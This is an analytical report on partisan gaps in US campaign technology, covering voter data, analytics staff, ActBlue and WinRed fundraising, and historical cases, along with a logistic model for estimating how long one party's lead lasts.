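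Kreiss published the first results in Good Authority's *The Democratic advantage in digital, data, and analytics isn't going away easily* (2015). The researchers had charted the careers of 626 campaign staff in digital, data and analytics. Democratic campaigns had hired 503 of them and Republican campaigns 123. Of the 339 on Obama's 2012 campaign, only 22 percent had worked mainly in politics, while 17 percent came from the commercial sector and 14 percent from technology or data firms. After that campaign, 27 of its staff founded 24 ventures. *Prototype Politics*, published the following year, gives slightly different totals of 507 Democratic and 123 Republican staff, with one person who worked for both sides counted in each.

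The book also breaks the staff down by campaign:

| Election | Democratic nominee's staff | Republican nominee's staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 34 (Kerry) | 6 (Bush) |
| 2008 | 131 (Obama) | 15 (McCain) |
| 2012 | 342 (Obama) | 87 (Romney) |

The 2004 row shows that staff numbers can be a misleading measure of capability. Kreiss notes that campaign professionals widely regarded Bush's data and internet operations as better than Kerry's, yet the researchers found almost six times as many staff on Kerry's side. This may be partly because campaigns can use consultants or party staff, who don't appear in their own headcounts. The researchers could also miss people with no LinkedIn profile, and they coded the earlier careers of 96 of Obama's 342 staff in 2012 as mixed or unknown. The data also don't measure how good the staff were at their jobs or whether their work won votes.

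Kreiss emphasises that Democrats attracted more people from outside politics. Obama's 2012 campaign had 106 staff who came mainly from commercial or technology employers, compared with 41 on Romney's. But they made up a larger share of Romney's staff, 47 percent against 31 percent of Obama's. The clearest Democratic advantage in these figures is therefore the size of the teams.

### Why one party pulled ahead

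In *Prototype Politics*, Kreiss argues that a party changes how it campaigns after it loses an election that its members believe they should have won. They look for reasons for the loss and for a model to copy, which he calls a prototype. After Kerry's defeat in 2004, Democrats found theirs in Howard Dean's primary campaign, which had lost but had drawn in programmers and technically skilled students. Thirteen former staff of the Dean campaign and of the effort to elect Wesley Clark, who had also relied on the internet, started 18 firms and organisations. But after McCain lost in 2008, Republicans concluded that no campaign could have overcome the state of the economy, so they had little reason to change.

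The people who bring new methods have usually worked in another field. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, helped build the organising website for Obama's 2008 campaign, and Dan Siroker came from Google and devised many of the campaign's analytics practices. Carol Davidsen, who had worked in telecommunications and cable, created a system for the 2012 campaign that used data from cable boxes to choose where to place television ads. But newcomers need experienced colleagues. Eleven people who had worked together on the 2008 campaign went to the Democratic Party or its organising arm for the 2010 midterms and then joined the re-election campaign. Another 22, who had not worked on the 2008 race, moved from the party to the 2012 campaign.

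Party investment holds this together. Databases decay and experts leave unless someone pays for both between elections.

Kreiss's account explains why Republicans, the out-party from 2008 to 2012, were still far behind at the end of that period, even though several scholars had argued that the out-party has the stronger incentive to innovate. But the theory rests on three presidential defeats, and it is easy to decide in hindsight that a party "should have won" an election if it changed afterwards. A forecaster who wants to use the theory should therefore record how a losing party explains its defeat in the first few months, before its spending shows whether it is changing.

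### The Republican response

Romney's defeat fits the theory well. For the party's 2013 review, the Republican National Committee asked 227 Republican campaign professionals to compare the parties on 24 campaign activities. They rated Democrats ahead on all but one, and furthest ahead on voter data and analytics. Seventy percent of the Republican pollsters surveyed thought Democratic polling had been better than their own. The respondents had just lost, so their answers partly reflect their mood, but they had little reason to flatter their opponents.

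The review called the digital problem "less of a technology problem and more of a culture problem". It recommended creating an analytics institute to run experiments in the 2013 and 2014 elections, hiring a chief technology and digital officer by 1 May 2013, and setting up a school to train 500 managers and staff in its first year. It also urged the party to recruit from universities, commercial firms and Silicon Valley, much as Kreiss's theory would predict.

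In early 2014 the RNC launched Para Bellum Labs, an in-house unit modelled on a start-up. According to FEC records, it spent about $11.5 million on data and digital work that year, including staff, servers and software. The RNC says it began giving every registered voter individual predictive scores in 2014. In a press release (Republican National Committee, 2015), its chairman, Reince Priebus, credited the party's first engineering and data science team with creating the scores for the 2014 midterms.

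Observers disagreed about when this closed the gap. In May 2015, Kreiss wrote that Republicans might not catch up quickly, and in June Fortune (2015) reported that they had not yet matched Democratic skills. By March 2016, *Which Side of the Aisle Benefits from Data-Driven Politics?* (Morris, 2016) had summarised a report in the Economist that the talent gap had closed, although Republicans still found it harder to build a single database. The Koch network stayed out of that year's presidential race, which, according to AdExchanger, deprived the RNC of i360's data services after months of planning a joint effort.

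After the election, an RNC official claimed that Republicans had the better data, according to Missourinet's *GOP turns tables on Dems, brings data and tech advances into Missouri* (2017). He cited Hillary Clinton's complaint about the data she had inherited from her party. This is weak evidence of a Republican lead, because a losing candidate has reasons to blame her party and an RNC official has reasons to agree with her. It is also consistent with rough parity.

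### Technology-company staff in the Trump campaign

Donald Trump's campaign also managed without a large team. In 2016 Facebook, Google and Twitter assigned staff, known as embeds, to work directly with presidential campaigns, often in the campaigns' offices. Kreiss and McGregor interviewed staff at the companies and the digital directors of campaigns for *Technology Firms Shape Political Communication*. They concluded that the embeds acted almost as consultants, helping to shape strategy and content as well as selling advertising.

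Gary Coby, who directed Trump's digital advertising, told the researchers that companies wanting his business "needed to send bodies to us in Texas", where the campaign had its digital office. Clinton had more than 200 digital staff of her own, according to Endeavors' *Hashtag Politics* (2017), a University of North Carolina article about the research. Trump had far fewer and spent nearly $90 million, half of his advertising budget, on digital platforms. PBS reported that his team produced 100,000 pieces of digital content on a busy news day.

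The companies did not set out to favour one party. They kept separate teams for Republicans and Democrats and offered embeds to every presidential campaign, according to *Partisan Programming*, a report by Campaign for Accountability, an advocacy group critical of the companies. They wanted advertising revenue, publicity and good relations with future lawmakers. Trump had more use for the help. Kreiss told Endeavors that he expected such support to level the field between campaigns with large and small teams.

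Nobody will ever know how much the outside suppliers' help mattered, as Kreiss and McGregor acknowledge in their BuzzFeed News article about their findings, *Forget Russian Trolls. Facebook's Own Staff Helped Win The Election*. Their evidence comes largely from interviews with people who had reasons to stress their own importance. The case is still the closest precedent for a general-purpose AI tool, because the suppliers sold the same product to both parties and the campaign with less expertise of its own relied on them more.

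### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British-run data firm, also worked for Trump in 2016 and became much better known than the embeds. It supplied one of the campaign's three voter databases, and the RNC supplied another, according to The New York Review of Books. The firm advertised on its website that it had 5,000 pieces of information on each of 220 million Americans, including personality profiles. After an investigation, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office reported in 2020 that the firm had mostly used well-known methods and may have exaggerated how much data it held.

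Cambridge Analytica supplied data to the campaign, but there is no good evidence that its personality profiles changed votes or worked better than ordinary support scores. A forecaster should not count the firm as a separate Republican advantage in 2016.

### Record card

Republican progress on voter scores and on experiments should be dated separately. Republicans built voter scores and hired analysts, and reports from 2014 to 2016 can be used to date that recovery. Their progress on experiments is much harder to follow, partly because campaigns keep results secret. The Analyst Institute had run more than 800 experiments by 2022, according to Democracy Fund Voice, which funds it. No comparable public count exists for Republicans.

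| | Democratic lead in scores and staff | Democratic lead in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 2008, with Obama's first presidential campaign | 2007, when the Analyst Institute opened |
| Other side matched it | Between 2014 and 2016 | No clear date |
| Length | Six to eight years | At least six years, to the Republican review of 2013 |
| Main evidence | Kreiss's staff counts, Catalist's Ohio contacts, the RNC's scores in 2014 and press reports in 2015 and 2016 | Issenberg's reporting and the RNC's own proposal for an analytics institute |
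| Confidence in the dates | Good for the start, fair for the end (within one cycle) | Good for the start, very poor for the end |

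## The third past case: online fundraising platforms

Campaigns need money to use voter files and analysts, and since the 2000s they have raised a growing share of it online. ActBlue, the shared Democratic platform, opened in 2004. Republicans had no equivalent until WinRed launched in 2019. Most of the party's leading campaigns adopted WinRed within about a year. It has never handled as much money as ActBlue, though, and by 2026 it was falling further behind.

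### How a shared platform works

A campaign sets up a donation page on a fundraising platform and puts the link in its emails, texts and ads. The platform charges the donor's card and forwards the money to the campaign, which makes it a conduit under election law. Conduits must itemise every gift, however small, so researchers can count small online donations that a campaign could otherwise report as a lump sum.

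ActBlue Express lets donors save their card details and then give to any campaign on ActBlue with a click or two. About 169,000 people signed up for it in the third quarter of 2016 and 1.8 million in the same quarter of 2020, according to ActBlue. WinRed has a similar feature, and its *2025 recapped* reports that 47 percent of that year's donors had a saved profile.

A donor can also split one payment among many candidates. In Daily Kos' *Over 700 000 raised and counting*, a volunteer describes building ActBlue pages that list dozens of Democrats and let visitors give to one or all of them. The pages raised $220,000 in the 2018 cycle and $13.5 million in the 2024 cycle, and the volunteer sent no emails or text messages.

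The platforms fund themselves through fees. ActBlue, a nonprofit, has long charged 3.95 percent of each gift. WinRed, a for-profit company, began by charging 3.8 percent plus 30 cents. On a $100 gift, WinRed's fee was 15 cents higher than ActBlue's, but on a $10 gift it was 68 cents, compared with 40 cents for ActBlue.

Each campaign gets its own donors' names and contact details and can ask them to give again. The platform keeps their saved cards, so after a campaign ends, its donors can still give to the party's next candidate in a few seconds.

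### Why size matters

Each saved card helps every campaign on the platform. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people click on a link to Ames's donation page. One in ten gives if they have to type in a card number, and two in ten give if the platform already has the card. If Ames is the platform's first candidate, nobody has a saved card and Ames receives 100 gifts. If 600 of the 1,000 have already saved their cards through other campaigns, Ames receives 160 gifts, 120 from people with saved cards and 40 from everyone else. Some of those 40 will save their cards too, which helps the next candidate.

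Suppose instead that the party's campaigns are spread over three platforms, each with saved cards for 200 of those 600 people. Whichever platform Ames chooses, only 200 visitors have a card saved there, and Ames receives 120 gifts. The party loses money by using three platforms, even if all three have excellent software.

ActBlue's growth fits this pattern. Between the 2016 and 2020 cycles, both counted through September of the election year, the number of campaigns and groups raising money on the platform rose from 6,200 to 21,229, and the number of donors rose from 3.2 million to 13.6 million. The average raised per campaign or group also rose, from about $102,000 to $178,000, so the newcomers weren't just dividing up a fixed pool of money. But many more Americans were giving to politics in 2020 than in 2016, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the growth came from the platform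 itself.

### Fifteen years without a Republican equivalent

Matt DeBergalis and Benjamin Rahn founded ActBlue, which registered with the FEC on 4 June 2004, according to ProPublica's *Actblue STATEMENT OF ORGANIZATION Filings*. It grew slowly at first. Statista's *Democratic Donation Platform ActBlue More Successful Each Election Cycle* gives donation totals of $329 million for the 2014 cycle and more than $1.6 billion for the 2018 cycle. Over the same four years, it became the main way for individuals to give to Democratic candidates for Congress. Its share of their individual contributions rose from about 19 percent in the 2014 cycle to 55 percent from January 2017 to September 2018, according to a FiveThirtyEight analysis cited by Ballotpedia.

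Republicans tried several times to build something similar. Slatecard launched in 2007 as an answer to ActBlue but never became the party's common platform. Later, firms such as Anedot and Revv sold usable donation pages to Republican campaigns, but each had its own customers and its own saved cards. Their rivalry left the party like Ames's party with three platforms.

WinRed ended most of this in June 2019. Revv supplied the payment technology, and Data Trust, the company that maintains the Republican voter file, was its partner. President Trump's campaign and the national party committees backed WinRed, which gave other candidates a strong reason to join. It had processed only $184,321 by the end of June 2019, but it took in $24.9 million on 30 September 2020 alone. WinRed's *Zero to $1,000,000,000 in 15 Months* reports that the platform raised its first billion dollars in 15 months, compared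 with 12 years for ActBlue. It also reports that WinRed handled 52 percent of the money raised by the 40 top-fundraising House and Senate campaigns, a group in which it includes the national party committees.

### How much of the gap WinRed closed

Both platforms report their receipts to the FEC. Comparing their receipts over the same days in October is the fairest test, because both parties are then fundraising as hard as they can. The table adds longer periods where figures exist for both. Its percentages are calculated from the reported totals.

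| Period | ActBlue | WinRed | WinRed as a share of ActBlue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 October 2020 | $293 million | $156 million | 53% |
| 1–19 October 2022 | $163 million | $57 million | 35% |
| 1–16 October 2024 | $307 million | $107 million | 35% |
| Calendar year 2020 (approximate) | $3.50 billion | $2.24 billion | 64% |
| 2023–24 cycle | $3.82 billion | $1.69 billion | 44% |
| January 2025 to June 2026 | $1.93 billion | $0.75 billion | 39% |

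The October figures come from ProPublica's *Actblue PRE-GENERAL Filings* and *Winred PRE-GENERAL Filings*. WinRed reached about half of ActBlue's level within 16 months, then dropped to about a third and stayed there. WinRed's receipts fell after 2020, from $258 million in the first half of 2021 to $184 million in the first half of 2023, according to ProPublica's *Winred MID-YEAR Filings*.

These figures slightly exaggerate both the speed of the catch-up and the size of the remaining gap. Republicans already raised money online through other vendors before 2019, so some of WinRed's early billions simply moved from those vendors. Some Republican campaigns still use Anedot, whose receipts are missing from the table. The platforms' own announcements give higher totals than their FEC filings. WinRed, for example, reports $1.8 billion for the 2024 cycle. ActBlue's announcements also include donations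 to state candidates and charities. ActBlue says $388 million of the $586 million it announced for the second quarter of 2026 went to federal campaigns.

The gap in donors is wider than the gap in money. According to Politico's counts, quoted in Political Wire's *The GOP’s Big Small Donor Problem* and *Republicans Face a Small Donor Problem* (both 2026), WinRed had roughly 1.5 million donors in the 2026 cycle, down from 2.2 million in 2022, while ActBlue went from 4.9 million to about 6.6 million. WinRed's donor count fell from 45 percent of ActBlue's to 23 percent. Talarico, who won the Texas Senate race, had about as many donors on ActBlue as all Republican candidates and committees had on WinRed.

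Large donors offset part of the Democrats' lead in small gifts. Raw Story's *‘Just apocalyptic’* (2026) reports an analysis by the election data site VoteHub, which found that Democratic candidates had raised $589 million in gifts under $200 by the end of September 2026, compared with $140 million for Republicans. Cheques of $2,500 or more made up 37 percent of Republican candidates' money and 25 percent of Democrats'. Super PACs also helped Republicans. One Republican group spent more than $124 million on ads for Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton. Because popular candidates attract both donors and voters, a win by the better-funded candidate doesn't show that the donations caused it.

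WinRed also depends heavily on Trump and attributes its 2024 growth "in large part" to him. After the midterms, Political Wire's *Grassroots Supporters Are Refilling Trump's War Chest* (2026) quoted Politico's judgement that Trump had monopolised Republican fundraising for a decade while the rest of the party's ability to raise money had withered.

### A misleading comparison

McKenna found that federal committees reported paying $347 million to WinRed, Anedot and Revv in the 2024 cycle and $297 million to ActBlue. These payments alone may not mean that Republicans had the larger platforms.

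McKenna warns that these figures are payments from committees to platforms, and don't measure what donors gave or what the companies earned. The totals for fundraising platforms can include donations that passed through the company as well as its charges. As a rough check, a 4 percent fee on everything ActBlue received in 2023 and 2024 comes to about $150 million, half of what committees reported paying it. The same fee on WinRed's receipts comes to about $70 million, a fifth of the reported Republican total of $347 million, so most of that total must be something other than ordinary fees.

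Trump's committees account for much of the WinRed total. McKenna thinks this likely reflects both the size of Trump's fundraising and the way committees report these transactions, and she cautions against concluding that other Republicans didn't use WinRed. Anedot's payments were spread across dozens of smaller campaigns, and the largest she lists is Senator Ted Cruz's, at $1.1 million. The Democratic total was also fairly concentrated, with Kamala Harris's and Joe Biden's committees together reporting $123 million of the $297 million.

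### Tired donors

Sending one more appeal costs a campaign almost nothing, and many campaigns have the same people on their lists. Each campaign gains by asking again, but they all lose if donors get tired of the appeals and stop giving. AI and other cheaper ways to write appeals could make this problem worse.

WinRed lost about 30 percent of its donors between 2022 and 2026. This may reflect such fatigue, but another, simpler possibility is that people give more when the other party holds the White House, as Democrats did in 2022 and Republicans did in 2026. ActBlue's *Small-Dollar Donors Shatter Records* reports that the platform raised nearly $1.8 billion in 2025, 41 percent more than in 2021, even though its users also receive plenty of appeals. If WinRed's donors don't return when Republicans next lose the presidency, fatigue will become the more likely explanation.

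### The pre-ticked boxes

In 2020 the Trump campaign used WinRed donation pages with a pre-ticked box authorising repeat payments. Donors who missed it paid every month and, from September, every week. The New York Times reported in April 2021 that Trump's campaign and its allied party committees had refunded 10.7 percent of the money they raised on WinRed in 2020, compared with 2.2 percent for Biden's equivalent operation on ActBlue. Across all WinRed users, refunds came to 7.2 percent in the third quarter of 2020, according to ProPublica's *WinRed October 2020 Quarterly Report* (2021). Donors also ask for refunds for other reasons, such as having given more than the legal limit, but those reasons applied to both parties.

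Some Democratic groups on ActBlue also used pre-ticked boxes, and ActBlue began phasing them out in 2021. That May, the FEC unanimously recommended that Congress ban them. Several state attorneys general investigated both platforms. WinRed sued to stop Minnesota's inquiry, arguing that only federal law applied, and lost on appeal in 2023.

WinRed's receipts fell in the years after the dispute. The party may have lost donors because of the boxes, but the end of a presidential campaign would have reduced giving anyway.

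### The investigations of ActBlue

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to investigate whether people were using online platforms to make illegal donations, either from abroad or in someone else's name. He singled out ActBlue and asked for a report within 180 days. Greenwood (2026), in *GOP Investigations of ActBlue Face Uncertain Future*, reports that the Justice Department's criminal investigation was still open on 30 November 2026. It was unclear how actively prosecutors were pursuing it or whether they would bring charges. ActBlue denies wrongdoing.

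House Republicans have made the most detailed case against ActBlue. Their committees published three staff reports arguing that it knew of fraud, including foreign donations, and weakened its safeguards anyway. Their evidence included a training guide that told staff to "look for reasons to accept contributions", according to The BL:UF's *Republicans Say ActBlue Covered Up Foreign Donations*. At a hearing on 10 June 2026, ActBlue's chief executive, Regina Wallace-Jones, invoked her Fifth Amendment right not to testify and left the committee's questions unanswered. That is not evidence of guilt. ActBlue responded the same day that WinRed had "Real Answers to Give" about its own conduct.

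The day after the hearing, a federal judge blocked a lawsuit that Paxton had brought as Texas attorney general, ruling that it was retaliation for ActBlue's role in funding Talarico. Paxton dropped the suit in November, after losing the Senate race. The House inquiry seems unlikely to continue, because Democrats won control of the chamber. Missouri's attorney general opened a separate investigation in September.

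Donors kept giving throughout. ActBlue's second quarter of 2026 was its best on record outside a presidential year. But a party that relies on one platform could lose much of its income quickly if prosecutors or a court shut that platform down, and Republicans run the same risk with WinRed.

### Record card

Republicans needed better data to catch up on voter files, and scarce specialists to catch up on analytics. For online fundraising, they could have bought all the technology they needed at any time after 2004. Catching up still took fifteen years because they had to agree to use the same platform, and no single vendor or candidate could bring that about alone. Once they had agreed, campaigns switched within about a year, but adopting the software did not give them a donor base like the one ActBlue had accumulated.

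Republicans had little to fear from ActBlue for much of those fifteen years, because it handled a modest share of Democratic money until after 2014. Counted from the 2018 cycle, when ActBlue carried most individual gifts to Democratic congressional candidates, the Republican response took only about a year. The card therefore gives separate dates for having a shared platform and for the money and donors that use it.

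| | Democratic lead in having a shared platform | Democratic lead in money and donors |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 2004, when ActBlue opened | Uncertain, but large by 2018 |
| Other side matched it | 2019 to 2020 | Not by November 2026 |
| Length | About fifteen years | At least eight years and continuing |
| Main evidence | ActBlue's FEC registration, and WinRed's share of leading Republican campaigns' money in 2020 | FEC receipts since 2020 and Politico's donor counts for 2022 and 2026 |
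| Confidence in the dates | Good for both (within a year) | Poor for the start, good that it has not ended |

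## Deriving rules from the cases: how long leads last and what ends them

The record cards for voter files, analytics and fundraising describe six leads that lasted from about six years to fifteen or more. People remember these leads partly because they lasted, so a forecaster who studied only these would expect every new lead to last. To make the sample less biased, we add four less famous cases: direct mail, Howard Dean's online organising, peer-to-peer texting and Twitter.

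### Four less famous cases

Direct mail meant sending fundraising letters to long lists of possible small donors. Republicans got a head start in the mid-1970s, according to the Associated Press's *GOP Outspent Democrats 3 to 1, FEC Reports* (1985). Herrnson and Menefee-Libey, in *The Dynamics of Party Organizational Development*, credit much of the growth to William Brock, who took over the Republican National Committee (RNC) after the 1976 election. Under Brock, the RNC's direct-mail contributors rose from 350,000 to 1.2 million, and their gifts averaged less than $30. Democrats copied the method after losing the presidency and the Senate in 1980. Charles Manatt, the new chairman of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), borrowed $2.4 million to start a programme and expanded the committee's list from 30,000 names to 500,000. By about 1985, mail paid for most of the DNC's work.

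The Republicans kept their lead in money for much longer. Their party committees raised 5.5 times as much as the Democratic committees in the 1982 cycle and still 1.8 times as much in the 1998 cycle (FEC 1999). Democratic committees first pulled ahead in the 2010 cycle, when they raised $618 million to the Republicans' $542 million (later FEC figures). Large donors and control of the White House also affect these totals, so mail explains only part of the gap.

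Dean's campaign for the 2004 Democratic nomination used the internet to let supporters organise and donate. Karpf, in *The MoveOn Effect* (2012), describes conservatives repeatedly failing to build their own versions of the progressive groups that grew up online in those years. Republican voters caught up much sooner than Republican organisations did. They had lagged on some political uses of social networking sites in 2008, but Pew Research Center (2011) found that 40 percent of Republican voters on these sites had used them for politics in the 2010 midterms, compared with 38 percent of Democratic voters.

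In peer-to-peer texting, volunteers send prepared messages one at a time and answer the replies. Bernie Sanders's campaign for the 2016 Democratic nomination used it widely, and Republican firms were selling their own versions by the 2018 midterms. That suggests Republicans lagged by two or three years, but public counts of use by party are hard to find.

Of the four cases, only Twitter has good figures for both parties on two dates. Williams and Gulati found that 54.5 percent of House Republicans and 18.7 percent of House Democrats had accounts in January 2010 (*Communicating with Constituents in 140 Characters or Less*, 2010). Two years later, the shares were 87.3 percent for Republicans and 80 percent for Democrats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Networking and Constituent Communications*.

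### The leads side by side

| Lead in | Leader | Years to parity | Main evidence | Confidence in the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter files, from 2002 | Republicans | About 6 | Interviews and press reports of near parity by 2008 | Good start, fair end |
| Voter files, from 2008 | Democrats | 8 to 12 | GOP Data Trust's admission that it trailed, later RNC spending, DNC trouble in 2019 | Fair start, poor end |
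| Voter scores and analytics staff, from 2008 | Democrats | 6 to 8 | Staff counts, the RNC's scores in 2014, press reports | Good start, fair end |
| Experiments, from 2007 | Democrats | At least 6, end unknown | The RNC's 2013 proposal to start its own institute | Good start, very poor end |
| Shared fundraising platform, from 2004 | Democrats | About 15 | ActBlue's registration, WinRed's rapid spread | Good |
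| Online money and donors, by 2018 | Democrats | Not reached after at least 8 | FEC receipts and donor counts | Poor start, good that it continues |
| Direct-mail programmes, from the mid-1970s | Republicans | About 10 | Herrnson and Menefee-Libey | Fair |
| Party committees' receipts, by 1978 | Republicans | More than 30 | FEC totals | Poor start, good end |
| Online organising, from 2003 | Democrats | Unclear | Karpf on organisations, Pew Research Center on voters | Good start, very poor end |
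| Peer-to-peer texting, from about 2016 | Democrats | 2 or 3 | Dates when firms and campaigns began using it | Poor |
| House members' Twitter accounts, by 2010 | Republicans | Nearly reached by 2012 | Counts of accounts | Fair start, good for the near-parity |

Seven of these leads have an estimated end date. Their median length is about ten years, but they range from two years to more than thirty, so the median isn't much use by itself.

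### Measuring a lag

To compare leads in adoption, a forecaster can use the S-shaped curve of diffusion. The usual formula for it is the logistic curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here p(t) is the share of a party's campaigns that use the tool at time t, measured in years, and t0 is the date when half of them use it. The speed of the spread depends on k. At t0, the share rises by k/4 a year, so k = 0.8 means a rise of 20 percentage points a year at that point. The constant e is about 2.718.

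Suppose the two parties have the same k, but one is L years behind. The gap is widest midway between the dates when each party reaches half. At that moment the leader is L/2 years past its halfway date and the other party is L/2 years short of its own. Putting those values into the formula and subtracting gives

widest gap = tanh(kL/4)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. For short lags the result is close to kL/4, the yearly growth at the halfway point multiplied by the lag. The earlier example of a six-month lag treated growth as a straight line and gave gaps of 30 points for a fast climb and 5 for a slow one. On the curve the gaps are 33 and 6.

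A forecaster usually has two shares and wants the lag. The logit of a share p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and on this curve it equals k(t − t0). Subtracting one party's logit from the other's leaves kL, so

L = (logit of leader's share − logit of other party's share) / k

In an invented example, 70 percent of party A's campaigns use a tool, up from 50 percent a year ago, and 40 percent of party B's do. The logits of 70, 50 and 40 percent are 0.85, 0 and −0.41. Party A's logit rose by 0.85 in a year, so k is 0.85. Party B's lag is (0.85 + 0.41)/0.85, or about 1.5 years. The widest possible gap is tanh(0.85 × 1.5/4), or about 30 points, which is the gap now. In another 18 months party B should reach 70 percent and party A about 89.

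The calculation assumes that every campaign will eventually use the tool. If party B has decided against it and stays at 40 percent, the formula will give a lag of 2.5 years next year and 3.5 the year after. A lag that grows by a year every year is therefore a sign that the party has chosen not to adopt the tool, rather than that it is adopting it slowly.

The House Twitter figures don't fit the assumption that k is the same for both parties. Between January 2010 and January 2012, k was about 0.87 for Republicans and 1.43 for Democrats. A forecaster who had known the Republican rate in 2010 and applied it to both parties would have put the Democrats 1.9 years behind. The forecaster would have predicted that 57 percent of Democrats would have accounts by 2012 and that the gap would narrow from 36 points to 30. In fact, 80 percent had accounts, the gap was 7 points, and the lag had shrunk to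 about seven months.

Democrats may have moved faster because they were copying something Republicans had already tried. But the 2010 elections also replaced many members, and the two counts used different rules, so some of the change may not be adoption.

The choice of measure can also hide a change like this. The Congressional Research Service judged that the party gap on Twitter was similar in 2009 and 2012, because Republicans made up 60 percent and then 56 percent of the members of Congress with accounts. That share partly depends on how many seats each party holds, and Republicans had gained many by 2012. A forecaster should ask what share of each party uses a tool before asking which party most of its users belong to.

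### What makes a lead last or vanish

Scholars and campaign staff have offered several explanations for the party gaps, but each fits only some of the cases.

Parties often start to catch up after a defeat. Democrats rebuilt their direct mail after 1980 and their voter file after 2004, and Republicans hired analysts after 2012. But a beaten party doesn't always look to technology. Klinkner, who studied the national committees of losing parties from 1956 to 1993, found that Republicans responded by improving campaign technology and fundraising, while Democrats changed how they chose delegates and presidential candidates, as they did after losing in 1968. Democrats were losing ground with voters faster than Republicans in this period, yet Republicans built extensive campaign services first.

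Herrnson and Menefee-Libey argue that a crisis creates an opening, but an ambitious person has to use it. Brock had just lost a Senate seat and wanted a new base in Washington. The two parties' Senate campaign committees went through the same crises as the other national committees but changed later, partly because they had no one like Brock. Forecasters can predict a defeat much more easily than the arrival of the right chairman.

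Karpf proposes that the party out of the White House has more reason to innovate. This fits Dean's campaign and the founding of ActBlue, but Republicans launched Voter Vault and WinRed while they held the White House, and they were still behind on analytics after four years out of it. Congress also provides a counterexample. Republicans were the minority there throughout the period that Williams and Gulati studied, and they led on Twitter, but earlier, in 2008, Democratic candidates were more likely to use Facebook and the parties were about equally likely to open YouTube channels. Williams and Gulati suggest that Facebook suited the Democrats' tradition of grassroots organising, while YouTube was equally useful to both parties.

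Shared infrastructure looks like a better explanation, since campaigns that use one database or donation platform, such as VoteBuilder or ActBlue, add to it for the next campaign. But sharing a system doesn't guarantee that it stays up to date. Republicans also had a single national voter file in 2002, and they lost that lead in about six years.

A party can also lead because more skilled people want to work for it. Kreiss's counts of Democratic staff are the strongest evidence for this, but George W. Bush's 2004 campaign had better data than John Kerry's with far fewer technology staff. The supply of staff can also change quickly. Good Authority reported that very few people had worked in digital, data or analytics jobs on more than one campaign, so a party has to keep recruiting. A 2026 CalMatters opinion article argued that Democrats had alienated many technology founders and investors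 since 2016. If engineers have moved too, Democrats would lose one source of their earlier advantage, but the article is mainly about founders and investors.

User effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, help explain why ActBlue has kept its lead in donors. They help only Democrats because Republican campaigns don't raise money on ActBlue. User effects did not protect the Republican lead on Twitter, because both parties were using the same network. A lead can also last without them. The Republican advantage in party money lasted more than thirty years, even though adding one donor to a mailing list doesn't make the list more useful to another donor.

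A party's lead tends to be shorter when outside companies supply the technology, because they want to sell to everyone. Twitter was free to both parties, and in 2016 the technology companies offered staff to both. Online fundraising is the exception, because Republicans took years to settle on one platform even though the software was on sale.

The remaining explanation is donors' willingness to pay for tools. But the Koch network's money produced a rival to the RNC's own data operation, and Democratic donors funded new groups and then neglected them. Karpf's *Rethinking Political Innovation* gives the example of the New Organizing Institute, which began training progressive digital campaigners in 2005, was most powerful around 2012 and closed in 2015. He argues that funders favor the newest projects and leave too little money for maintenance.

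Steady spending seems to matter more than large donations. *The Transformation of Political Institutions* (Galvin, 2012) found that piecemeal investment in staff and information gradually transformed both national committees, though at very different times. Party data staff told Baldwin‐Philippi that maintaining the voter file was their most important work, and that people overlooked it. One described it as "a lot of cleaning and maintaining, and kind of boring hard work".

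The cases suggest judging how long a lead will last by what the leading party builds up as it uses the tool. Twitter accounts and texting software gave the leading party little that the other party couldn't get quickly. Donor lists, records of conversations with voters and experienced teams take years to build, and leads that rested on them lasted longer. The shared fundraising platform is the main exception to this pattern.

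### Do new tools help the strong or the weak?

Political scientists debate a related question about the internet. The normalisation hypothesis predicts that online politics will come to resemble offline politics, so strong parties stay strong, while the equalisation hypothesis predicts that cheap new tools will let weaker parties compete on more equal terms.

*Party Competition on the Internet in the United States and Britain* (Margolis and Resnick, 1999) compared parties' websites and how easy they were to find. In July 1998 the Yahoo directory listed 632 American party sites, and well over half belonged to Democrats or Republicans. But the Libertarian Party's site had nearly 80 percent as many inbound links as each major party's national committee site. Margolis and Resnick concluded that the American evidence leaned towards normalisation but was "hardly conclusive". Koc-Michalska et al.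 later judged that most research had favoured normalisation.

Money also mattered on early Twitter. Williams and Gulati found that House members who had raised more for their last campaign were more likely to have an account, posted more and had more followers. But their model explained only about a quarter of the variation in who had an account, and less of the variation in posting and followers.

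Some evidence also supports equalisation, especially once a tool has become common. Gainous, Segal and Wagner (2018), in *Is the equalization/normalization lens dead?*, found that by 2016 social media's usefulness to congressional campaigns no longer came from higher spending. Fischer, in *Level Playing Field or Politics as Usual?*, found that the two sides in Swiss referendum campaigns were more evenly matched on Facebook than in newspaper advertising, particularly from 2014. A party that uses a tool more may also not benefit more from it. *Does Campaigning on Social Media Make a Difference?* (2017) cites Australian research in which the Greens appeared to gain more from social media than the larger parties, probably because their voters were younger.

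Neither the equalisation nor the normalisation hypothesis predicts which of the two main American parties will lead, since both parties are rich and well organised. The hypotheses are more useful for predicting what happens after a tool spreads. The American studies fit a pattern in which well-funded campaigns adopt a tool first and money matters less later. Twitter's spread between the parties looks like equalisation, while online fundraising looks more like normalisation because ActBlue's donors keep giving. The difference again depends on whether using the tool builds up something the other party lacks.

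### Where the derivation can go wrong

The biggest weakness is the small number of cases. The table has eleven rows, but the number of independent tests is closer to six or seven. The Democratic defeat in 2004 shaped the party's voter file, analytics and online organising, and the two rows on online fundraising describe the same platforms. Leaving out leads that have not ended also makes the average lead look shorter than it is.

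Stories about winners distort the record further. Fortune reported that after Barack Obama's victories, much of the credit went to his technology staff, whom audiences at technology conferences treated almost like rock stars. If the economy had helped John McCain win in 2008, reporters might have written about McCain's database instead. But losing campaigns can get attention too. Culture Digitally's *Political Prototypes* (2013) observes that people remember Dean's losing 2004 campaign for its digital innovations, while Bush's winning use of technology is often an afterthought. The press also tends to miss routine work. In a sample of 130 news articles, Baldwin‐Philippi found that coverage of campaigns often overshadowed the parties' data maintenance. A forecaster should look for what technology the losing side had and what each party was doing between elections.

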